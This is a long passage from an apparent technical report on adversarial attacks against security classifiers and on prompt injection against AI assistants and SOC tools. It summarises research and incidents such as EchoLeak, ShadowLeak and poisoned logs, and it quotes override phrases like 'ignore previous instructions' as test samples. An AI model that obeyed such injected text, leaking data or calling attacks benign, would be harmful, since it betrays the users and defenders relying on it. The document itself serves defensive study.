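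Adding 20 imports typical of one harmless category cut the share of malware the detector caught from 87.5% to 30%. The detector assigned 99% of the files it missed to the intended category. Choosing the imports for each file worked better than adding popular or random ones. The attack only adds entries, so it should leave the program's function intact, but this is inferred from the attack's design, which is weaker evidence than a test of the running malware. Ignoring imports the program never calls might help a detector resist the attack, just as removing unused permissions defeats some attacks on Android classifiers.

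### A weak stage in Gmail's malware scanning

Nasr and colleagues, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, attacked Magika, one of the programs Gmail uses to identify the type of an attached file. Gmail can't practically run every advanced scanner on every attachment, so it uses the file type to choose a suitable one. Magika is a neural network that reads the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file. It doesn't detect malware itself, but if it mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF may never reach the PDF scanner.

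Google had published Magika's parameters and was using the same ones in Gmail, so the researchers had white-box access. They used gradients to choose which bytes to change, and only made changes in places, such as comments, where they wouldn't break the file. Across seven common formats, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

They tested Gmail itself with only one file, a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners had missed. They altered it and sent it to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. They had to remove the ".pdf" extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner, however Magika classified it. The file still opened in a PDF viewer on Ubuntu Linux, but on some systems the attacker would have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension. With only one file,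 the test shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

Retraining Magika and keeping the new parameters secret cut the attack's success rate to 35% with 10 changed bytes, but an attacker could raise it again by training several substitute models and fooling them all at once. Under the defence that Google eventually deployed, even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

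### Phishing pages and network traffic

Phishing detectors use features such as a page's address, code, text and logos. An attacker can often change the code without changing what the visitor sees, for example by adding hidden links. Removing the bank's logo may defeat a detector that checks for copied logos, but it may also make the page less convincing. In *Adversarial attacks on phishing webpage detectors via heuristic search techniques*, Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo search in the problem space with gradient-free methods such as beam search, which keeps the few best candidates at each round.

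Intrusion detectors are harder to attack in this way because the features of network traffic depend on one another. Suppose a detector uses the total bytes, the number of packets and the average packet size of a connection. A connection that sends 600,000 bytes in 1,000 packets has an average of 600 bytes per packet. A gradient attack might lower the average to 300 and leave the other two features unchanged, but no connection can have that combination of values. The attacker can reach that average by splitting the data into 2,000 packets, but the higher packet count may itself raise the score.

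*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that a real attacker can't see a deployed detector's gradients, and that these systems aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries. An intruder may not learn that an alert went off until somebody cuts the connection. The paper considers blind changes more practical because they require no knowledge of the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reached a similar conclusion, especially for detectors whose models keep changing. Both arguments assume the attacker lacks access to the detector, so they would be weaker for a published detector such as Google's Magika.

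### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that security teams haven't made defences against adversarial examples a priority because criminals use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

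The researchers also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 pages received uncertain scores and needed an expert's review. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found evasion tricks known for decades.

A contest in 2021 supported the same view. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so counting queries left out much of the effort, which was people's time.

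This evidence has an important gap because the 9,000 pages were ones the detector was unsure about. A good gradient attack is designed to produce a confident wrong answer, so it would never have reached the experts' queue. A company that misses such an attack probably won't report it to an incident database either. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove their claim.

Experiments with automated attacks suggest that an attacker who can't see the target detector may do better with random changes than with a search tuned to a different model. In AMG's tests, a version trained to evade EMBER got past commercial antivirus products 2.3% of the time, while one that made random changes did so 11.7% of the time. Košťál and Jureček describe a similar result from a 2018 reinforcement-learning study of malware evasion. On one set of files, the trained attacker reduced the median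 number of VirusTotal engines flagging a file from 54 to 26 out of 65, but random changes reduced it to 16.

The main reply to Apruzzese and colleagues is that attackers use simple tricks because searching for inputs that evade a detector takes a lot of effort, and software is reducing that effort. Pierazzi and colleagues warned in 2019 that criminals could sell automated evasion as a service. Košťál and Jureček had to repair several of the academic tools and restart processes that froze, which suggests that the tools weren't ready for such use even in 2026.

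Language models may remove some of this work. *LLMalMorph* (2025) used an open-source language model, without special training, to rewrite parts of the source code of 10 malicious programs in six ways. More than 72% of the 618 variants had lower detection rates than the originals. In four programs examined more closely, at least 66% of the evasive variants still worked. A lower detection rate doesn't mean that a variant escaped every product, and the method needs source code, which someone who has only bought a finished program lacks. But an attacker loses little when a variant fails, and newer models can probably produce more that work.

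As of 2026, Apruzzese and colleagues' claim about gradients still seems right. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using them, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and adds no new observations. Nasr and colleagues argue that an attacker should use gradients against Magika, but they also know of very few real attacks that used them. This is less reassuring than it was in 2022, because a language model can rewrite malware without gradients. Attackers could therefore automate evasion on a large scale even if the claim remains true.

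### What layered detection adds

Changing a file's contents doesn't remove the traces that the attack leaves elsewhere. If the emailed invoice in the earlier example got past a file classifier, the EDR software and the firewall would still record what its script did next. If the attacker then used the clerk's password to reach the payroll system, the login system would record the clerk's account logging in to a machine it had never used. The attacker can disguise each step but can't skip the steps the attack depends on. But these traces appear only after the program has started, so some damage may already have occurred.

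Suppose a file detector misses 20% of attacks, a behaviour detector misses 30% and a network detector misses 40%. If their failures are independent, the share that all three miss is

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024

or 24 attacks in every 1,000. If an attacker finds a way to evade the file detector every time, the other two still miss only 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because an attack that fools one detector is often harder for the others to catch too. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attacks come from careful intruders who test their tools against common security products and work slowly through legitimate programs, and each detector misses 90 of these 100. The table keeps the overall miss rates at 20%, 30% and 40%, and assumes that failures are independent among these 100 attacks and among the other 900.

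| Missed by | Careful attacks (100) | Other attacks (900) | All attacks (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File detector | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Behaviour detector | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Network detector | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| All three | 73 | 9 | 82 |

Now 8.2% of attacks get past all three detectors, more than three times the first estimate, although none of the detectors has become worse. In the extreme case, where the other two detectors miss everything that the file detector misses, the figure is 20%. To find the real figure, a team has to run the same attacks past all its detectors and count how many get past every one, because separate test results for each product don't show how often the detectors miss the same attacks.

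Real products share weaknesses. Dautartas and colleagues altered files to fool their own detector, then submitted them to VirusTotal, where the number of engines that flagged them fell by 54.5% on average. A second antivirus product that reads the same features may therefore add less protection than its test results suggest. One layer can also depend on another. In Gmail, a mistake by Magika could keep a file from reaching the scanner most likely to catch it.

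A behaviour or network detector that examines different evidence is more likely to catch what a file classifier missed. The CERT Coordination Center's notice on Cylance recommended adding such checks at the email server, the web proxy or the network. Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, combines machine learning with other methods at every layer. The early layers block attackers who make many attempts, and the system delays its final decision, which makes it harder for a spammer to work out what triggered it.

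Extra layers also produce extra alerts. Three detectors that each raise 1,000 false alarms a day can give the SOC up to 3,000 to review. The SOC could reduce that number by requiring two detectors to agree, but an attacker would then need to evade only two detectors instead of all three.

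## Prompt injection: when data is read as instructions

Prompt injection can make a language model work on a different task from the one its operator set, whereas an evasion attack makes a classifier get its assigned task wrong. If the language model controls tools, it may delete a file or email the attacker.

### One sequence with no enforced boundary

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise an email from a supplier. As in any LLM application, the model receives the system prompt, the employee's request and the email as one sequence of tokens. The application marks the role of each part, such as system, user or tool output (anything a tool has fetched), with special tokens around it, but these are part of the same sequence.

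Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's request and to treat tool output as information, not instructions. But models only learn a tendency to do this, and no separate mechanism stops a sentence in the email from affecting the output as if the employee had written it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes markers and written warnings as useful practices that don't create a hard security boundary.

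Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) showed in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the style of a text can outweigh its role markers in a model's internal state. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads this internal state, to recognise which role's markers surrounded a piece of text. The training text was identical for every role, so the probe could only learn the effect of the markers. They then put a whole conversation about gardening, including the model's own reasoning, inside user markers. On average, the probe gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text. The researchers found the same pattern when text that sounded like a user's request arrived as tool output, which is the usual situation in an indirect injection.

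This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues used attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning. When another model reworded these attacks to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that style helps cause the failure.

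### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker is the user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who tries to make a sales chatbot offer a large discount on a car. In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in content, such as the supplier's email, that the system reads for someone else. The employee who asked for the summary has done nothing wrong, so suspending their account wouldn't stop the attack.

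Some cases fall between direct and indirect prompt injection. A user may copy text from a malicious website and paste it into their request without noticing that the text contains instructions. The user then submits the instructions directly, but is the victim of the attack rather than the attacker.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its provider has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from prompt injection by saying that a jailbreak defeats the intentions of the model's designer, while a prompt injection defeats those of the user. This distinction fits indirect injection well but not the car discount, where the victim is the business that runs the chatbot. Usage also varies, and OWASP counts jailbreaks as direct prompt injection.

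For a defender, the more useful difference is often in the output. A content filter may recognise the forbidden material that a successful jailbreak produces, but it may miss a polite, ordinary email that a hijacked assistant sends to the wrong person.

### Why SQL injection is a misleading comparison

Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He has met many security professionals who assume the two problems are alike, and he worries that they will expect a similar fix.

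Suppose a website looks up customers by name. A badly written program pastes the visitor's text directly into a command in SQL, the language that many databases use. If the visitor types a piece of SQL instead of a name, the database may run it. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a blank where the name should go, and the database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the blank, so it can only treat the visitor's text as a name.

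A language model has no such blank, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C argues that training a model to prioritise instructions, marking the data and detecting attacks all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a classic confused-deputy attack, someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. A supplier can't read an employee's inbox, for instance, but the employee's AI assistant can. Developers can usually fix this flaw in a conventional program, but he thinks they can't fix it in a language model, so they should limit what the model can do once someone has fooled it. He recommends a rule from an online discussion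 that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email should have no tools that the company wouldn't give the stranger. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong technology for the task.

Suppliers of these models have reached similar conclusions. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says indirect injection is not a problem engineers "solve" and move on from. OpenAI, in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions it is authorised to take. It advises security teams to verify who the agent is acting for.

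### Can a model keep data separate?

Some researchers are trying to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. Before a model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In an ordinary model, the word "delete" has the same embedding in the system prompt as in a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) divides the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*), a rotation of 90 degrees. The application decides which text to rotate, so an attacker can't change the text's label by writing fake markers. Further training teaches the model to use the difference.

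They tested the method on six open models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, without training them on any examples of attacks. The table shows average success rates for indirect injection on four standard test sets, two from each of two benchmarks. The ordinary models also received markers and a written explanation of which text was data.

| Test set | Ordinary model | Model with rotated data |
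|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks like those in its training set | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, other attacks | 45% | 36% |

These results weaken David C's claim that a model makes no distinction, because the label now reaches the model in a form the attacker can't forge. But they support his practical conclusion. The database's parser guarantees that a name can't become a command, whereas a model with rotated embeddings only learns to treat data differently, and often fails to do so. The benchmarks also use prepared attacks, and an attacker who designed one for this model might succeed more often.

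*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that prompt injection can't be perfectly prevented in models that use the same embeddings for instructions and data and don't enforce a separation between them. Even if the proof is right, it leaves open whether a different architecture could succeed.

Even if better separation stopped a model from ever following instructions in its data, the model could still pass on false information. A summary of a complaint has to depend on what the complaint says, so whoever wrote the complaint can influence the summary by lying.

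### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it "zero-click", because the victim didn't have to open a link or approve anything. Its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sent an email containing instructions to someone in the organisation.
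2. Copilot retrieved the email as material for a response, alongside the organisation's own content.
3. The model followed the instructions, gathered data from outside the email and encoded it in a web address in its output.
4. The software that displayed the output automatically sent a request to that address, which carried the data out of the organisation.

Each step used a function that Copilot was supposed to have. Researchers at the security company Aim Security also had to get past a prompt-injection filter, a link-removal feature and a list of approved web domains. The data left through a Microsoft service on that list, so a firewall rule against unfamiliar addresses would probably not have helped.

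Microsoft published the advisory on 11 June 2025. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the company fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known exploitation against customers. Aim Security's attack was a controlled demonstration. Microsoft rated the flaw's potential severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

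An earlier flaw in the same product shows why the fourth step mattered. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and put the results into a link, but the data only left if the user clicked it. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak needed no click, so even a cautious employee could not have stopped the attack.

ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, would have been harder for the victim's SOC to detect. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive data in a connected Gmail inbox and request a URL containing that data. The request came from the provider's servers, so it might not have appeared in the logs of the user's browser or the company's devices. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. Their report wasn't evidence of a campaign against real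 victims either.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Designers of defences against prompt injection have repeated a mistake from research on evasion by testing them against fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero for attackers, and designed attacks for each one. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. They worked in four ways:

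- Some changed the prompt. Spotlighting marks parts of the input to make the intended task clearer, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Others trained the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters used a separate classifier to look for injections.
- The last group relied on something the attacker wasn't supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they must have come from the content it read.

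In the automated attacks, software repeatedly proposed texts, scored the defended system's responses and used the most promising attempts to write new ones. Against most of the injection defences, a language model wrote the new attempts and could make up to 800 queries per task. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. The adaptive search raised that rate to 96%. The next table shows results on the same benchmark for two general-purpose models, and the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed under each defence.

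| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

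The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a vendor who tested a filter with that model and attack could report perfect protection even if the filter did nothing. PIGuard resisted adaptive attacks best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

Human participants and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because a scenario counted as a success if any one of hundreds of people solved it. Among the individuals who tried every scenario, the best succeeded in 75%.

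The attackers had advantages that a real outsider might lack. They could see the defended system's responses, and the automated attack on the filters also received the filter's confidence score. Someone who emails another company's assistant usually sees neither, though they may be able to buy the same product and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether the defences could withstand a determined attacker, not to measure how much effort an attack takes. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attempts.

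### How the number of attempts changes the result

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. Ye and colleagues allowed only one attempt, with no chance to revise the injection. Their agent had to summarise a web page and could run commands on a computer that held a file of secrets. An ordinary injection in the page made the agent upload the file in 0–2% of attempts on most of the models, including the GPT-5 family, and in 26% on one small open model. A stronger injection, which imitated text that the model normally trusts, succeeded in 56–70% of attempts.

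Low rates also add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* = 2%, the attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 64% chance in 50. Sending the same text repeatedly would probably do worse, because the attempts wouldn't be independent. An attacker who learned from each failure could do better. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, successful automated searches needed a median of 13 to 46 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence.

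The competition shows the same effect. In one challenge on GPT-5, only 2.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 1.1% with MELON, yet participants eventually beat every challenge. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones. A supplier who quotes a rate for a current model should also give the number of attempts per task and say whether the attacker could adapt.

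### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

Another approach is to accept that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that untrusted input should be unable to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. The simplest agent that meets this standard chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. It could send a customer a link to their last order, but it couldn't answer a question about what the order contained.

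The dual-model pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison described in 2023, lets an agent do more. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. If the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in an email and send him the agenda, the quarantined model extracts the address, and ordinary software stores it under a name such as ADDRESS. The privileged model then tells the software to send the agenda to ADDRESS without seeing the address itself, so an instruction in the email can't reach the model that chooses the actions.

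It can still corrupt the data, however. If the email tricks the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address, the agenda goes to the attacker even though the privileged model chose the right action. CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, addresses this weakness. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, before anyone has read any untrusted text.
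2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the result.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a written policy checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

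A policy could, for example, forbid sending a private document to an address that came from an email. The protection doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack. Nasr and colleagues didn't test CaMeL and similar designs because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where the agent sets its plan before it reads the attacker's text. They add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

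The policies also have to match what the user wants. An agent that emails today's schedule to the user's boss has to include calendar entries in the message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls an entry could then alter the message, but could not add an action to the plan. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it gives little protection to a user who pastes an attacker's instructions into that request.

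Fixing the plan in advance rules out a lot of useful work. An employee can't tell the agent to do whatever a support ticket requires, because the ticket is untrusted and the agent has to plan before reading it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. They don't give a score for the same model without CaMeL, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall the defence caused. They also warn that the extra model calls add delays and that a policy has to be maintained for every tool, which could be a lot of work in a company with hundreds of them.

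The drawbacks are greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner can't look at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the privileged model write branches in advance for situations such as an unexpected pop-up. The average plan grew to about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. At best, the agent kept 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test. An attacker could also show it a fake pop-up to steer it into a branch that led to a malicious site. CaMeL's policies don't help much here, since a click at the same point on the screen may be harmless or disastrous depending on what is there.

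Nikolaou and colleagues identify another limit. In their SOC example, an agent may cut a computer off from the network only with the incident-response team's approval. CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so a plan without an approval step may run through a long investigation and fail at the end. Their extension checks the whole plan before it starts and can return it to the model for repair. It may reject some safe plans because it simplifies how loops behave.

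### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline that developers can apply without building a new kind of agent. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's example is an email assistant that could read a malicious message, search the inbox and forward what it found. Removing any one property stops the attack, but the user also loses some functionality.

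| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Work it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Summarise messages from strangers, including new customers |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | Answer questions about the user's own mail |
| Outside action | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each message | Reply to new contacts on its own |

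None of these changes protects completely. A criminal may have taken over a trusted sender's account, or the sender may unknowingly forward a malicious message. If people have to approve every message, they may stop reading them, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Meta acknowledges this problem and says the rule does not prevent less serious results of injection, such as a false statement in a summary.

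EchoLeak also shows how easily a developer can miscount an agent's properties. Copilot read outside email and had access to private data. It also had the third property, because the software that displayed its answers could send requests to the outside world, but a developer might have missed this when Copilot was only answering questions. To apply the rule properly, a developer has to check everything that happens to the agent's output as well as its list of tools.

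An agent can change its combination of properties during a task. Meta suggests that an agent could browse the web without access to private data, then switch permanently to working with confidential files on internal systems, with outside communication disabled.

### Injections on the public web

In April 2026 Google published a study of prompt injections planted on public web pages. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for phrases typical of known attacks. Most matches were harmless, often because the page was an article about prompt injection. Google's Gemini model sorted the matches by apparent intent, and people reviewed the results.

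Many of the remaining injections were pranks, such as hidden text meant to change an assistant's tone. Some website owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context or to recommend their business over competitors. Others tried to keep AI agents away, and one directed them to a page that never finished loading. This is a sponge attack delivered by indirect injection, much like OverThink. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and several contained commands to delete the files on a user's computer. Google judged these malicious attempts unsophisticated and thought most came from individuals who were experimenting or playing pranks.

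Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in size between the monthly archives, which could account for part of the rise. The search probably missed attacks with unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media as well as private email, which was the route for both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. The study is reasonable evidence of growing interest but a poor guide to the total number of attempts.

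It also doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", but Google had only looked at the pages. A planted injection can cause harm only if an agent reads the page, the model follows the text, and the agent has a tool or some other way to carry out the action. The file-deleting commands, for example, would have no effect through an assistant that can't run commands.

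Neither Google's study nor the EchoLeak and ShadowLeak disclosures document a loss to a real victim. To confirm one, an investigator would need the planted text, a record that the agent read it, and evidence that this led to the harmful action. A website's owner can delete the text at any time, so the only surviving copy may be in the agent operator's logs, if the system recorded what the model received.

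## Attacks on the AI tools that a SOC uses

An attacker who wants to inject text into a company's email assistant has to get a message to it. The SOC's own assistant can be easier to reach, because the SOC records what attackers send and passes those records to a model for analysis.

SOC assistants mostly do three jobs. They triage alerts by classifying each one, for example as benign, suspicious or malicious. They also summarise incidents, turning perhaps hundreds of log entries into a paragraph, and recommend responses such as blocking an address. Typically, software fetches a batch of logs or alerts from the SIEM, adds it to the prompt and asks the model for a classification, summary or recommendation.

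### Why security logs are unusual input

Someone probing a company's website for weaknesses can write text into its logs. For each request, the web server records the time, the response code, the number of bytes it returned, the web address requested and the user agent, a line of text in which a browser identifies itself. The visitor chooses the address and the user agent, and can put a sentence in either. A failed login may also record whatever the visitor typed as a username.

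Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, call the resulting attack log-substrate prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need an account or have to know the assistant's prompt. A single web request can contain both an attack and the text meant to hide it. The SOC can't prevent this by deleting the fields that attackers write, because the web address that contains an attack is also the evidence of it.

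### An experiment with poisoned logs

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on all three jobs. They generated 200 synthetic log entries for each job, of which 120 described attacks such as SQL injection and password guessing. They then added a short piece of text to one attacker-written field in each malicious entry. The text belonged to one of four classes:

- A direct override told the model to ignore its earlier instructions.
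- A false claim of authority presented itself as a note from a SOC administrator who had approved the activity.
- Imitated structure made the log appear to end early and added a fake verdict.
- Obfuscated text looked like encoded data. It only had a misleading prefix, so the experiment says little about instructions that really are encoded.

The undefended model received the fields as plain text. The first defence put tags around each field and included an instruction to treat the contents as untrusted data. The second added a filter to this that replaced suspicious phrases. The third used the tags without the filter and limited the output to fixed labels or prewritten sentences. Testing four attack classes on three jobs under four set-ups (no defence and each of the three defences) gave 48 conditions.

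The table shows how often the two most effective attack classes succeeded. A classification counted as a success for the attacker if the model labelled an attack benign. A recommendation counted if the model advised no action or discouraged escalation. A summary counted if the model accepted the injected instruction, left out the attack or concluded, contrary to the log, that the activity was benign.

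| Job and attack | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
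| Average over all four attack classes | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Direct overrides never got an attack labelled benign in the classification tests, and obfuscated text failed in every condition. A SOC that tested its assistant only with "ignore previous instructions" could therefore conclude that the assistant was safe. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier research, and it predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time against the undefended classifier.

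The averages in the last row understate the attacks' strength because they include the two classes that mostly failed. An attacker who used only the other two would succeed 50.5% of the time without a defence, 23.5% with fixed outputs and 22.5% with the filter. The filter would then be slightly stronger than fixed outputs, so which defence is strongest depends on which attacks the average includes.

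In classification, false authority was also more effective with fixed outputs (33%) than with tags alone (15%). Pandey and Bhujang suggest, but didn't test, that a false claim more easily leads the model to choose "benign" when it has few labels to choose from. Each result has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, which could explain some of the smaller differences in the table.

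### Why a check for "benign" misses harmful summaries

A SOC could catch manipulated classifications by searching for attacks that the assistant has called benign, because the label is the whole answer, but this search can miss manipulated summaries. In the undefended summaries with imitated structure, Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit benign labels, although 96% of the attacks succeeded. The assistant instead left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act.

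Their count of labels may be too low, since in the one successful summary they quote, the traffic "has been classified as benign". The check would still miss any summary that described an attempted break-in as a few unusual requests. To catch such a summary, the SOC has to compare it with the evidence, for instance by checking that it mentions every high-severity event a conventional rule found.

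### Do newer models resist?

The experiment tested one small, older model on synthetic logs. Real logs contain shortened fields and formatting errors, which could help or hinder an attacker. The attacker also couldn't revise an injection after it failed, and the model had no tools.

*StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) is the nearest thing to a replication. It tested four newer models by planting misleading text in alerts, logs, tickets, retrieved documents and the agent's stored notes. Some attacks split the text across several pieces of evidence that each looked harmless. Each model received 64 poisoned cases per job.

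In triage, the models gave the wrong severity in 27% to 56% of poisoned cases. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares call this "attack success", but it includes cases that the models also got wrong without an attack. Their paired degradation measure counts only cases that the model got right on clean evidence and wrong after poisoning. For Claude Opus 4.5, attack success was 34 cases and paired degradation was 14. The table shows paired degradation in triage.

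| Model | No defence | Suspicious text removed | Fixed severity rules | Full StateFence defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.9% | 29.7% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.8% | 28.1% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 25.0% | 34.4% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 31.3% | 9.4% | 6.3% |

Newer models therefore remain vulnerable, although the percentages aren't comparable with Pandey and Bhujang's. In Dai and Guerra-Manzanares's study, a wrong severity could mean "high" instead of "critical", which is a less serious error than "benign". The study also found triage more vulnerable than summaries, the opposite of the earlier result. The scoring may explain this, because triage required an exact label while a summary could pass with half of the required facts. The study's more explicit injections worked best on average, so it isn't safe to assume that newer models ignore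 plain instructions.

Removing suspicious text made triage worse on every model, probably because it also removed evidence that the model needed. It made the models worse at listing indicators of compromise too, such as the attacker's domain names and addresses. With a general-purpose filter, they found only 51% to 75% of the indicators. StateFence avoids this by saving a separate list of possible indicators before it filters the text.

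Its triage defence relies mainly on fixed rules. One rule sets the severity to critical when the evidence shows abuse of a privileged account, whatever the model's answer. The rules were effective partly because the researchers wrote them for the kinds of incident in the test. Only 12 cases used attacks designed around the rules, and the attacker couldn't refine those by trial and error. Adaptive attacks defeated other defences, so the low rates in the last column probably overstate the protection.

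### Malware that carries text for AI analysts

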